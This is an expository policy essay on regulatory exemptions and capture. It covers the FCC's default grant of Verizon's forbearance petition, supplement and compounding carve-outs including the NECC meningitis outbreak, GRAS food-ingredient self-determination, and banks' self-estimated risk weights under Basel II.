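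No commissioner had voted for an exemption as wide as the one Verizon received. The Democrats Michael Copps and Jonathan Adelstein voted no, which helped to produce a wider exemption than the one they opposed. The FCC had written no order, so only Verizon's text defined the exemption. Copps complained that "we provide industry the pen", and RCR Wireless' *FCC inaction frees Verizon's wired broadband service from common-carrier rules* reported that it was unclear which rules Verizon had escaped.

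CompTel and several of Verizon's competitors argued in court that a tied vote normally leaves the law as it was, and that the FCC could otherwise avoid judicial review of any exemption by failing to act. Judge Randolph's opinion in *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007) rejected both arguments. The FCC had neither granted nor denied the petition, so Congress had granted it, and the court had no agency decision or reasoning to review. Randolph acknowledged that this might put the hardest cases beyond review. The former Senate aide had assumed the opposite three days earlier, writing that the default would let opponents appeal inaction.

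Other incumbents quickly asked for the same relief as Verizon. By 2007 the FCC had five members again, and it gave AT&T, Embarq and Frontier only part of what they wanted. It lifted price caps and similar controls on some of their business broadband lines, but kept the duties to connect competitors and charge reasonable prices. The comparison with Verizon is imperfect because the FCC's membership had changed, but it gives a fair idea of how much Verizon gained from the default.

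Defaults are rare. The FCC's *Petition to Establish Procedural Requirements to Govern Proceedings for Forbearance* (2009) counts four since 1996, against more than 120 petitions the agency had addressed, and the other three were narrow. But the threat of a default also affects votes, leading to concessions that this count misses. In the *Joint Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps and Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein*, issued in a case about SBC, another large telephone company, the two commissioners supported an exemption "with both reluctance and disappointment" because a deadlock would have given SBC its whole request.

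The 2009 rules came from a petition by five smaller carriers. A company seeking forbearance must now:

- specify each rule, service and area it wants exempted, and present its full case at the start;
- carry the burden of proof;
- get permission to withdraw or significantly narrow its petition late in the process.

The FCC must also vote on any draft order at least seven days before the deadline. The Free State Foundation's *Giving Forbearance the Red Tape Treatment* (2009) objected that some of the rules would make petitions easier to deny. The rules could not remove the default, because it is set by statute. A 2009 House bill would have deleted the default clause, but the clause remains in the law.

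### Did lighter rules bring more investment?

Invented figures can illustrate the investment argument. Suppose a company can spend 100 million dollars on new lines that have an even chance of earning 220 million or nothing. The expected return is 110 million, so it builds. If it must share successful lines with competitors at a regulated price, and success then earns only 180 million, the expected return falls to 90 million and it doesn't build. The two Republican commissioners made this kind of argument for Verizon's exemption, saying it would help the company extend its fibre network.

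The FCC also argued in 2007 that competitors who can't lease lines cheaply have more reason to build their own, and it pointed to companies that were already doing so. In *AD HOC Telecommunications Users Committee v. Federal Communications Commission* (2009), Judge Kavanaugh accepted the reasoning but called the FCC's conclusion "eminently debatable".

Opponents replied that most business premises had only one suitable line, which belonged to the local incumbent. They compared the FCC's reasoning to finding competition among airlines and concluding that there must be competition among buses to the airport. An owner without competitors can respond to lighter regulation by raising prices instead of building. Some competitors also could not offer any service without leasing lines. Cavalier, for example, leased copper lines and sold telephone, television and broadband together for about 80 dollars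 a month.

The national figures support neither side well, because they don't show what would have happened under the other category. The 2004 *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* noted that the United States had fallen to thirteenth in the world in broadband penetration. Twenty years later, more than 90 percent of American households subscribed to broadband. The United States has also had little experience of treating broadband providers as common carriers. A judge in the 2024 litigation counted only three years in 28 when they had that status, and even then the FCC waived rate regulation.

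### Capture or disagreement

Of these episodes, AT&T's tariffs of 1968 come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. The FCC had just found that letting customers attach harmless devices served the public interest. AT&T then filed terms that kept its monopoly on telephones, and the FCC let them stand over the Justice Department's objection. The filings show what AT&T wanted and what it did to get it. But there is also an innocent explanation, since the FCC said it did not yet know whether customers' own dialling equipment would be compatible with efficient service, and it eventually replaced AT&T's terms with a public standard. The earlier Hush-A-Phone decision meets the standard of proof less well, because AT&T's ban was older than the FCC and no policy had shifted.

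The broadband decisions look much more like disagreement over a vague statute. Kavanaugh observed that Congress had not chosen between a market-based approach and one based on equal access. Large interests argued on both sides, and courts upheld opposite classifications. The providers lobbied for the more lightly regulated category throughout, so their lobbying can't by itself explain why the FCC reversed itself in 2015, 2017 and 2024. A change of president better explains the 2017 and 2024 reversals. Copps later charged that the major companies had "spent more time undermining the statute than implementing it", in testimony reported by Common Cause, the advocacy group he advised. His charge describes the companies' intent, but it doesn't show that they caused the FCC's decisions.

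Verizon's exemption is harder to classify. Verizon wrote it and plainly intended it, and no majority of the FCC ever found that it met the statute's three conditions. Yet the commissioners did not yield to Verizon. Two opposed the exemption outright and the other two had voted for a narrower one, so it took effect by default. Evidence of capture would have to come from how the default clause got into the 1996 Act. The Senate aide recalled no floor debate on the clause and attributed it to impatience with the FCC and fear that long-distance companies would block deregulation of the regional Bell companies, including Verizon's predecessors. He favoured deregulation in his account and mentioned no request from the Bells, who had the most to gain.

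## Products and practices placed outside drug approval

Unlike Verizon's exemption, which covered one company, a carve-out covers every seller of a named product or practice, including those who enter the market decades later. It can therefore grow far beyond what its drafters had in mind. American law has carve-outs for dietary supplements and for medicines that pharmacists mix. For decades, FDA also chose not to regulate tests that laboratories make for their own use.

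An ordinary drug is much harder to bring to market. Before selling it, the maker must show FDA that it is safe, as a Florida Senate staff analysis of pharmacy law notes. Since 1962, the maker has also had to show that it works. The factory must follow good manufacturing practice, a federal code covering cleanliness, records and batch testing. The label must carry adequate directions for use.

### Supplements become food

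Congress kept supplements out of drug approval by classing them as food. Under the *Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act* (1994), a supplement is a product that people swallow to add to their diet and that contains a vitamin, mineral, herb, amino acid or similar substance. The maker may not claim that a supplement treats a disease, but may claim that it affects the body's structure or function, for instance that it supports healthy joints, if the label states that FDA has not evaluated the claim.

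Consumers wanted supplements kept outside drug approval. Congress found that almost half of all Americans regularly took them, and Senator Orrin Hatch of Utah, a state with many supplement makers, presented the bill as the wish of 100 million people (Congressional Record, 1994). The industry had also worked to alarm its customers. After FDA announced in June 1993 that it was considering new rules for supplements, sellers ran a campaign that included a television advertisement in which federal agents raided the actor Mel Gibson's home over his vitamin C. Congress cancelled FDA's announcement in the Act.

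There is a good case for sparing vitamins the full drug approval process. Most are safe at recommended doses, as Consumer Reports' *Testimony Before the House Committee on Government Reform* acknowledged while attacking the Act. And because nobody can patent vitamin C, companies have little reason to pay for large trials of it.

But Congress went further than this case requires. It required the government to prove every element of a claim that a supplement is unsafe, and told judges to decide the matter afresh instead of deferring to FDA. It also exempted supplement ingredients from the food additive law, under which a maker must show that an ingredient is safe unless it declares the ingredient generally recognised as safe. People who wanted to keep buying vitamins did not need these clauses, but sellers of riskier products benefited greatly from them. That makes industry influence plausible,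 though legislators who distrusted FDA could have written the same clauses on their own.

The Act also has a grandfather clause that exempts ingredients marketed in the United States before 15 October 1994 from safety notification. Any other ingredient is "new", and the maker must send FDA its evidence of safety at least 75 days before selling a supplement that contains it, unless the ingredient was already present in the food supply in a chemically unaltered form. The maker doesn't have to wait for FDA's approval.

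Congress provided no official inventory of old supplement ingredients like the one EPA had for old chemicals. Trade associations compiled their own lists, and makers have used them to argue that an ingredient is old. FDA doesn't accept a listing alone as proof. But the maker decides first whether its ingredient is old, and if it decides that it is, FDA receives no notice that might lead it to disagree.

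### Ten years to ban ephedra

Ephedra is a herb that contains stimulants called ephedrine alkaloids, and companies sold it for weight loss and energy. FDA opened its file on ephedra in 1995 and published the ban, *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated*, on 11 February 2004.

The Act let FDA remove a supplement that presented "a significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury. To ban ephedra, FDA argued that this standard required no proof of actual harm, according to The Tan Sheet's *DSHEA “Unreasonable Risk” Standard Does Not Require Proof Of Harm*, and that a risk was unreasonable if it outweighed the product's benefits. FDA did not try to prove that ephedra had caused particular deaths. Its argument was 363 pages long, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Ephedra Banned, Other Supplements to Follow?* (2004). Two manufacturers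 asked a court to block the ban, but the ban took effect in April 2004, and an appeals court upheld it in 2006.

So the burden of proof did not make a ban impossible, though EPA had lost its asbestos ban after about as many years of work under a statute with a similar phrase. But FDA took nine years to ban one ingredient. Part of the delay arose because makers had no duty to tell FDA when customers reported harm, so the agency had to prove its case with whatever reports doctors and patients happened to send. Congress did not require makers to report serious harms until 2006, two years after the ban.

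### The exemption for compounding

In compounding, a pharmacist mixes or alters drugs for an individual patient, for example by adding flavour to a child's medicine or leaving out an ingredient to which the patient is allergic. Allen (2007), a pharmacist, told a Senate committee about patients who could not swallow and lacked the muscle for repeated injections, and so needed medicines they could inhale or absorb through the skin. It would be unreasonable to require a clinical trial for each such preparation. For decades, the FDA left oversight of compounding to state pharmacy boards.

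By the early 1990s some pharmacies were mixing drugs on a scale closer to manufacturing. Congress tried to separate the two in 1997. A pharmacy that met certain conditions would be exempt from three requirements of drug law, which Dohm (2017), an FDA official, outlined in *FDA Oversight of Compounding*: approval, good manufacturing practice and directions for use. A report by Congressman Edward Markey's office (2012) describes the main conditions:

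- the pharmacy had a valid prescription for an individual patient;
- it used approved ingredients and did not copy drugs already on sale;
- it did not advertise the drugs it compounded;
- its state had an agreement with FDA on complaints about drugs shipped elsewhere, or else the pharmacy sent no more than 5 percent of its drugs out of state.

Eight compounding companies sued over the advertising ban. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that the ban violated free speech, but did not decide whether the other conditions could stand without it. FDA then relied on guidance, which has no legal force. In 2008 a court ruled in a second lawsuit, brought by ten pharmacies, that the other conditions remained valid, but FDA applied that ruling only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. For a decade, then, FDA did not enforce the exemption's other written limits in most of the country.

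The International Academy of Compounding Pharmacists, a trade association, opposed any federal limits and maintained that only state boards had authority over traditional compounding. When the FDA asked for samples of an injection that reduces the risk of premature birth, the association coached its members on how to refuse (Bogdanich and Tavernise, 2012, *U.S. Concern Over Compounders Predates Outbreak of Meningitis*). If an inspector saw the drug on the premises, the association told pharmacists to say that a patient was about to collect it.

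FDA had reason to want samples. In a survey of 12 pharmacies that took orders over the internet, 10 of 29 products failed at least one standard test. In a later survey, 12 of 36 usable samples failed. Both surveys were small. FDA officials described the first to senators almost a decade before the 2012 outbreak, according to Reuters' *How compounding pharmacies rallied patients to fight regulation* (2012).

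Three senators drafted a bill in 2007 to clarify FDA's powers. Nine pharmacists' associations opposed it, and it never got beyond a draft. According to FDAnews' *Pharmacist Group Opposes Legislation to Restrict Compounding*, the compounders' association gave much of the credit to people outside the trade, including tens of thousands of patients and prescribers, as well as campaigners on autism and women's health. Some of these people depended on medicines that no manufacturer sold. Drug makers also had a financial interest in the bill, since a narrower exemption would have left them with fewer competitors. One of them, Sepracor, spent $20,000 lobbying for it, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Sepracor, drug cos. fight against medicine mixing*.

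### What inspectors knew about the New England Compounding Center

The New England Compounding Center opened in Massachusetts in 1998. In 2012 it shipped more than 17,000 doses of a steroid for spinal injection from three batches contaminated with fungus. The resulting meningitis outbreak had infected 461 people and killed 32 by mid-November. Public Citizen's *New Law on Pharmacy Compounding May Increase Risks for Consumers* (2014) gives later totals of 751 infections and 64 deaths.

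Regulators had known about the company for thirteen years. *The New England Compounding Center and the Meningitis Outbreak of 2012* (2012), a report by Senate health committee staff, recounts the history. In 1999 the state pharmacy board privately warned NECC for sending doctors blank prescription forms. In 2002 at least two patients went to hospital with meningitis-like symptoms after injections of the same steroid, and FDA found bacteria in 5 of 16 unused vials.

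FDA and the board met in February 2003 to discuss whether NECC was a manufacturer or a compounder. FDA recorded that the findings "supported a compounding role", so it left the case to the state. FDA's inspectors recommended that Massachusetts stop NECC from producing until it could do so reliably, and that FDA go to court if the state refused, but neither happened. NECC told inspectors that it planned to expand from 13 states to all 50.

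In 2004 the Massachusetts board proposed a public reprimand and probation for NECC. The company's lawyer replied that publicity would bring investigations in other states and "devastating" costs, and in 2006 the board accepted a private settlement that required visits from an outside inspection firm. Six days after the inspection firm's final report, a jury convicted the firm's chief executive and chief compliance officer of fraud in an older case. FDA sent NECC a warning letter in December 2006, more than two years after the inspection that prompted it, and threatened action again in 2008 but took none. In 2011 the agency suspended inspections of compounders because its lawyers doubted its authority, according to Fox News' *FDA had many complaints on Massachusetts pharmacy, report says*. In July 2012, while NECC was still making the contaminated batches, Colorado sent the board photographs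 of NECC drugs without patients' names, but the board's director left the complaint in his email.

Comparing prescriptions with doses would have exposed NECC. State law required one prescription for every dose, so an inspector who counted 17,000 doses should have found 17,000 prescriptions. NECC instead shipped in bulk to clinics, and told at least one customer that it could use a staff member's name in place of a patient's. Clinics played a part in this because they wanted stock on the shelf before they knew which patient would need it. NECC's owners also had a second company, Ameridose, whose products were available to 3,000 hospitals through a purchasing group.

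The evidence that capture caused the failure is mixed. The compounders' lawsuits and lobbying were deliberate, and they helped to keep federal limits weak while FDA had evidence that products were failing tests. This meets much of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. But Congress had attached an unconstitutional advertising ban to the exemption, and the Senate staff, who blame "bureaucratic inertia", point out that nobody disputed FDA's general power over unapproved or contaminated drugs. NECC also had ties to the state. Its manager sat on a committee to revise the state's compounding rules, and one of its employees joined the pharmacy board. However, she did not take part in the board's decision on the settlement, and new national standards overtook the committee's work. Legal doubt gave officials an excuse for inaction, but they had enough power to stop NECC without a new law.

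### A new category, and copies of weight-loss drugs

In 2013 Congress dropped the advertising ban, which put the other 1997 conditions back in force nationwide. It also created a category called the outsourcing facility, which may compound in bulk without individual prescriptions but must register with FDA, submit to its inspections and follow good manufacturing practice. This gave hospitals a regulated source of stock. Registration is voluntary, and a pharmacy that doesn't register stays under the 1997 exemption and must have a prescription for each patient. Some state laws still allowed pharmacies to supply doctors' offices without prescriptions, and the trade association asked Congress for help, as Pink Sheet's *FDA Power v. State Laws* reported. Drug companies meanwhile petitioned FDA to put their own products on a list of drugs that nobody may compound. Gaffney's *In FDA Effort to Strengthen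 Regulation of Compounded Drugs* (2014) noted that this would protect the companies from competition as well as protect patients.

The exemption soon applied to a much larger market. Semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in the weight-loss drugs Wegovy and Zepbound, ran short after their launch. FDA does not count a drug in shortage as commercially available, so pharmacies could copy both. The tirzepatide shortage ended in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage in February 2025. The compounders' association, by then called the Alliance for Pharmacy Compounding, had asked for 60 days to wind down, according to its newsletter *Lots of letters* (2024). But many sellers carried on. In July 2026, nearly one in five patients on these drugs still used a compounded version, according to *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026).

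Price explains much of the demand. For *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?*, Semuels (2026) interviewed a 72-year-old woman who paid 250 dollars a month for compounded tirzepatide instead of 399 dollars for the brand, saving almost 1,800 dollars a year. Her doctor had declined to prescribe the drug, so she got it from a website after filling out a brief questionnaire. The lower price is a real benefit, but Congress did not create the compounding exemption to make drugs cheaper.

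Once the shortages ended, a pharmacy could make these drugs in quantity only if each one differed from the approved product in a way that mattered to the patient. Some pharmacies added vitamins. On 18 September 2026, FDA sent a warning letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. According to a Taiwanese news summary by 康 (2026), *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視*, FDA told the company that an added vitamin did not by itself make a significant difference, and that the volume of production suggested the claimed differences were a pretext. FDA also objected to websites that gave prescribers a list of ready-made reasons to choose from.

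Sellers of compounded drugs have trouble describing them consistently, because a compounded drug has to differ from the brand to qualify for the exemption, but customers want the same drug for less money. In its letter to the online seller *Directmeds.com Inc. dba Directmeds* (2025), FDA quoted advertisements that stressed the "same active ingredient" as the brand and objected that they implied the products were the same when they were not.

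Manufacturers of GLP-1 drugs have a commercial interest in FDA's crackdown on compounded versions. BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s* notes that Novo Nordisk, which makes Wegovy, has repeatedly told investors that compounding limits its growth. It also reports that three people went to an emergency room after taking one compounder's products. The safety concern may still be valid, but Novo's commercial motive is a reason to rely on FDA's inspections more than on the company's warnings.

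### Laboratory tests and the cost of waiting

A laboratory-developed test is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A hospital might build one for a disease too rare to interest a manufacturer. FDA believed that the 1976 law on medical devices gave it the power to regulate these tests, but for decades it generally chose not to. The exemption was therefore a matter of agency practice, and no written text defined its limits.

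Most such tests once served a hospital's own patients, and the doctor who ordered one could talk to the people who ran it. Large commercial laboratories later used the same freedom to test samples from all over the country. Their tests still qualified because qualification depends on where a laboratory makes and uses a test, not on how many patients it tests.

In May 2024 FDA issued a rule to end its tolerance in five stages, starting a year later. It planned to leave most tests already in use largely alone, which would have given existing laboratories an advantage over new ones, but the existing laboratories still fought the rule. According to MedTech Dive, the laboratory industry argued that the rule would slow test development and reduce patients' access, and that a federal programme already regulated laboratories. That programme checks whether a laboratory performs its tests accurately,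 but not whether the results give doctors useful information about a disease. FDA wanted to close this gap.

The plaintiffs were the American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, and the Association for Molecular Pathology, a professional society of the doctors and scientists who develop laboratory-developed tests. On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, in a federal court in Texas, struck down the whole rule. He held that Congress had never given FDA authority over laboratories' professional services, as the trade group's statement *Federal Court Vacates FDA Rule on Laboratory Developed Testing Services* explains. The ruling was among the first on a challenge to an FDA rule after *Chevron* deference ended, according to Arnold & Porter's *LDTs Are Not Devices Under the FDCA* (2025). FDA did not appeal.

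If FDA had written its rule twenty years earlier, judges would have owed its reading of the statute more deference, and fewer laboratories would have depended on its restraint. That restraint began as a sensible use of limited staff, and nothing suggests that laboratories had to lobby for it at the start. Their influence is much clearer in 2024, when they sued to keep it.

### Detecting growth beyond the purpose

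In 1994 Congress counted about 4,000 supplement products with sales of at least $4 billion. In 2019 FDA's commissioner estimated more than 50,000 products and $40 billion. Part of the increase comes from more people taking vitamins, which Congress meant to allow, so total sales are a poor guide to whether a carve-out has outgrown its purpose. A better measure would be the number of products with post-1994 ingredients that FDA had never heard of, but FDA could not compile it because the Act did not require makers to list their products. For laboratory tests, the better measure would have been the share of samples that came from outside the hospital, which laboratories did not have to report to FDA either.

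In 1997 Congress planned a suitable measure for compounding, agreements under which states would help FDA track pharmacies that shipped a large share of their drugs across state lines. NECC, which eventually had licences in at least 45 states, could hardly have gone unnoticed under such an agreement. FDA proposed several versions, but the matter was still unsettled in January 2024. That month the compounders' association asked the agency to support dropping the requirement, saying "It's been 27 years", according to *APC leaders talk MOU and more in FDA listening session* (2024).

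Delay also changes the politics, because a growing carve-out gains users who would lose by its repeal. Novo estimated that a million people took compounded versions of the weight-loss drugs in 2025, and they have more reason to write to Congress than patients who might be harmed later. Public demand can also widen a carve-out. In October 2026, a month after FDA's letter to Empower, the health department decided to let small pharmacies compound six popular peptides that FDA had never approved, as Lupkin (2026) reported in *Trump administration will allow pharmacies to make popular peptides*.

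## When the firm judges its own case: food ingredients and bank risk

Supplement makers use self-determination when they decide whether an ingredient counts as old. Self-determination takes two forms. Sometimes a firm decides whether a rule covers it at all, as a food company does when it concludes that a new ingredient needs no approval. In other cases the rule plainly covers the firm, but the firm measures how strictly the rule applies. Large banks do this when they estimate the risk of their own loans, which determines how much capital they must hold.

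Abuse is easier to detect in banking than in food regulation. A bank that understates its risk still has to report an estimate, which anyone with access to the records can later compare with the bank's losses. A food company that decides its ingredient is exempt may leave no public record.

### How an ingredient avoids approval

In 1958 Congress required companies to get FDA's approval before using a new food additive. But it excluded from the definition of "food additive" any substance that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS) for its intended use, based either on scientific evidence or on common use in food before 1958. So companies didn't have to petition FDA to use flour, oil or vinegar.

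To qualify for the exemption, a GRAS substance must meet the same safety standard as an additive, a reasonable certainty that it will do no harm, and its safety must also be common knowledge among experts. But FDA lets the maker decide whether its substance qualifies. GAO's *FDA Should Strengthen Its Oversight of Food Ingredients* (2010) explains that a company that decides it does may sell the substance without telling the agency. A company can therefore rely on experts' general recognition that an ingredient is safe even when few people outside the company know it is using the ingredient.

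FDA used to be more involved. It published a first list of GRAS substances in 1959, though it called a complete list "impracticable". In the late 1960s researchers found that cyclamates, a group of sweeteners on the list, caused cancer in rodents. FDA banned them, and President Nixon ordered a review of the other listed substances. According to *Secret Ingredients*, the review eventually covered 422 of them. From 1972 a company could ask FDA to affirm that a substance was GRAS, which involved public comment and a formal rule. In 1997 FDA said that this process took too many resources and proposed a simpler one, in which companies notify the agency that they have concluded a substance is GRAS. It began using the new process at once.

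Perrone (2026), in *FDA’s new additive list isn’t a ban — and won’t be checked*, dates companies' freedom to decide for themselves from 1997, while the federal health department, HHS, dates it from 1958. GAO's history supports the earlier date, since companies had never had to seek FDA's affirmation. The main change in 1997 was that companies that did go to FDA no longer faced public comment or received a formal ruling.

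The notice system is voluntary, and FDA gives one of three replies:

- it has no questions about the company's conclusion, though it has made no determination of its own;
- the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the conclusion;
- it has stopped evaluating the notice because the company asked it to.

The third reply gives companies an easy way to avoid FDA's questions. They can withdraw their notice and sell the ingredient anyway, as Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini point out in *Out of balance* (2023).

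### Who makes the safety judgment

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices that companies sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012 and recorded who had judged each ingredient safe and who had chosen that person. Matouskova and colleagues did the same for 403 notices from 2015 to 2020.

| Who judged the ingredient safe | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
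|---|---|---|
| An employee of the company | 22% | 30% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the company hired | 13% | 13% |
| An expert panel chosen by the company or its consultants | 64% | 57% |

In the first study, no company had used a standing panel chosen by a third party, the arrangement that Neltner and colleagues considered least prone to conflicts of interest. Ten people filled 433 of the 1,004 seats on the 290 panels, and one person sat on 128 panels. In 2017 FDA published draft advice on choosing panels, which recommended against using standing panels or letting the people who organize a panel sit on it. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from the next three years followed the advice, and that seven people held 46 percent of the seats in their sample.

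These figures prove that conflicts of interest were common but not, as Neltner and colleagues acknowledge, that anyone approved an unsafe ingredient. An employee may judge honestly, a company has a reputation to protect, and experienced panelists may know the rules best. NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* noted that several food safety experts challenged the work. Matouskova and colleagues infer from the repeat appointments that the favoured panelists often agree with the companies that hire them. That is plausible, but a company has no reason to send FDA a notice when its panel has doubts, so the public files would show agreement even if the experts were independent.

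The studies probably show the more careful part of the industry, because they cover only companies that chose to notify FDA. Neltner and others estimated in 2011 that companies had cleared about 1,000 substances without notifying the agency. The flavor industry's trade association has its own panel, which has cleared more than 2,700 flavorings. The association tells FDA what the panel decides, but the agency doesn't review the decisions.

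FDA rarely asks companies about GRAS determinations they haven't submitted. Neltner and colleagues found only one instance in fifteen years. After reports of serious injuries and deaths among young people who drank alcoholic beverages with added caffeine, FDA wrote to four makers in 2010 to ask whether they had determined that this use of caffeine was GRAS. None of them had, and FDA found out only because people were hurt.

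### From ending self-affirmation to reporting it

In 2010 GAO recommended that FDA require basic information about every GRAS determination. FDA generally agreed, but ten years later it had addressed only a few of GAO's criticisms, according to *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020). In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told FDA to explore a rule that would "eliminate the self-affirmed GRAS pathway", as quoted in Steptoe's *Trump Administration’s First Unified Agenda Lists FDA Proposal to Overhaul GRAS Regulations*.

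FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), a rule proposed on 11 August 2026, would keep the pathway but require companies, with some exceptions, to notify the agency that they had used it. Such notices are now voluntary. FDA acknowledges that it has no authority to require approval before sale, so a company could sell an ingredient while the agency was still reviewing the notice. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) adds that FDA does not claim that failing to notify would by itself make a food illegal. The agency would only count the failure as one factor when choosing which ingredients to examine.

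Ingredients already on sale would get easier treatment. In the year after the rule takes effect, a maker could file an ingredient's name, its uses and proof that it was on the market, without explaining why it is safe. FDA would then have an inventory of old ingredients, much as EPA had for old chemicals in the 1970s. It would still have to find the dangerous ones itself. The consumer group CSPI (2026) called this a major gap and urged New York's governor to sign a state bill that would make companies disclose the safety evidence for ingredients already in use.

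Even a list would be an improvement, because FDA says it learned of problems with several ingredients, including tara flour, only after they had reached the market or people had fallen ill. But the agency may lack the staff to use the notices. Its nominated commissioner, Heidi Overton, said in September that FDA needs more support to carry out the plan (Zimmerman 2026, *RFK Jr’s food policy priorities need more resources to implement*). The law firm AGG expects a significant legal challenge (*Self-GRAS No More?*).

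In October 2026 the rule was still a proposal, and officials repeated at a webinar that the exemption from approval would remain (Sherman, 2026, *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments*). Comments close on 9 December. If FDA adopts the rule as written, the first compulsory notices for new ingredients will be due about twenty months after it publishes the final version. JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS* explains that a Senate bill would go further by treating food with an unlisted GRAS ingredient as adulterated, and therefore illegal. Kennedy has also asked Congress to give FDA more power over ingredients.

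The industry benefits from the exemption, but there is little evidence that it captured FDA. Congress wanted to exempt common foods, and FDA gave up formal affirmation because it took too many resources. The conflicts of interest that Neltner and colleagues found arise whenever a company chooses who judges the safety of its ingredients, whether or not anyone lobbied for that arrangement.

### How banks came to measure their own risk

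In banking, industry groups openly asked for self-determination. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. Banks prefer to hold less of it because borrowing is usually cheaper. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from many countries, set a common minimum in 1988:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent.

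Under this first accord, every ordinary loan to a company had a risk weight of 100 percent. A bank needed $8 million of capital for $100 million in such loans, whether it lent to a secure multinational or a struggling start-up. Banks therefore had a reason to sell their safest loans, which earned little interest, and keep the riskier ones.

In the late 1990s, the Institute of International Finance, which represents large banks, and the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which represents derivatives dealers, argued that regulators should recognize banks' own models of credit risk. The Basel Committee had already agreed in 1996 to let banks use models for the risk of trading losses. Supporters said that banks knew their borrowers better than any regulator did, and that basing capital on real risk would remove the incentive to keep bad loans and sell good ones.

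The Committee accepted part of this argument in its second accord, Basel II, published in 2004. A large bank could estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year and, under the advanced version, how much the bank would lose in a default. The Committee still set the formula that turned these estimates into a risk weight, and national supervisors had to approve each bank's models.

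If a bank's model gives the 100 million dollars of loans a risk weight of 40 percent, the bank needs only 3.2 million in capital instead of 8 million. The Basel II formula produces that weight for a default probability of about 0.17 percent, assuming a typical corporate loan that has two and a half years to run and would lose 45 percent of its value in a default. Higher estimates quickly become expensive:

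| Estimated chance of default in a year | Risk weight | Capital for 100 million in loans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% | 40% | 3.2 million |
| 0.5% | 70% | 5.6 million |
| 1% | 92% | 7.4 million |

A bank that reports 0.17 percent when the truth is 1 percent therefore holds less than half the capital that the formula demands.

Political scientists disagree about whether the big banks captured Basel II. Ranjit Lall, in *From failure to failure* (2012), argued that they did, through early and privileged access to the Basel Committee. Kevin Young, in *Transnational regulatory capture?* (2012), agreed that the banks had a great deal of access but found that it often failed to change the outcome. The record supports Young on the banks' largest request, which was for regulators to accept models of a whole loan portfolio, including how likely borrowers were to default together. The Committee refused because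 it thought nobody could yet test such models properly.

Regulators also knew before adopting the accord that it might reduce capital. When American agencies asked 26 institutions to estimate its effects, the results implied a 15.5 percent fall in their combined minimum capital. The agencies responded by delaying the accord and adding safeguards.

### Whether banks shaded their estimates

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a 2016 working paper by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, used German loan records to compare loans that had gone through the same recession. German banks moved their loan portfolios to the new approach in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard weights. The banks' estimates were too low by between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights than the others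 but defaulted more often and lost more money.

The banks charged higher interest on the loans made under the models, which suggests that their loan officers knew about a risk that the regulatory estimates left out. This is the best evidence in any of the studies that the banks understated the risk deliberately, rather than making honest mistakes with new models.

Mike Mariathasan and Ouarda Merrouche followed 115 banks in 21 countries for *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* (2014) and found that the average risk weight fell once a supervisor had approved a bank's models. The fall was larger at banks that were short of capital, and in countries where the legal framework for supervision was weak or supervisors had many banks with approved models to watch. Banks may also have lowered the average by moving into safer lending at the same time. That would not obviously produce this pattern,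 though the study had data only on whole banks, not individual loans.

In *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), Matthew Plosser and João Santos studied American syndicated loans, in which several banks lend jointly to one borrower. Each bank makes its own estimate of the same borrower's chance of default, so any differences must come from the banks. Banks with less capital gave systematically lower estimates. Across a portfolio, the gap reached as much as one percentage point, enough to raise a bank's main capital ratio by up to a third. The low estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates the banks charged.

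All three studies suggest that banks were most optimistic when they had most to gain, but none shows that the models were worthless. When the Basel Committee compared banks in 2013, it attributed up to three quarters of the variation in their average risk weights to real differences in what they owned. But comparing banks with each other can't reveal an error that all of them make. The European Central Bank checked the models themselves between 2016 and 2021, and the corrections it required added about 275 billion euros to the risk-weighted assets of the banks it supervised.

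### A floor under the total

In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how much a bank can gain from its models. Under the output floor, a bank adds up its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its own models where it has approval to use them and once with the Committee's standard weights. It must then use whichever is larger:

- the modelled total;
- 72.5 percent of the standard total.

Suppose a bank has two portfolios of 100 million dollars each, both with a standard weight of 100 percent. Its models give a weight of 40 percent to the first and 90 percent to the second, for a total of 130 million. The floor is 72.5 percent of 200 million, or 145 million, so required capital rises from 10.4 million to 11.6 million. But if the models instead give the second portfolio 110 percent, the modelled total is 150 million and the floor has no effect. The bank then keeps its 40 percent weight on the first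 portfolio even if that estimate is badly wrong.

The floor therefore caps a bank's overall gain at 27.5 percent of the standard total, but it doesn't correct any single estimate. Banks with many safe mortgages object that it also penalizes banks whose models are accurate. A bank whose true risk lies well below the floor gets no reward for making its lending safer, and may even do better by swapping some safe loans for riskier ones. The objection is fair, and this drawback comes with a rule that works without anyone having to prove a model wrong.

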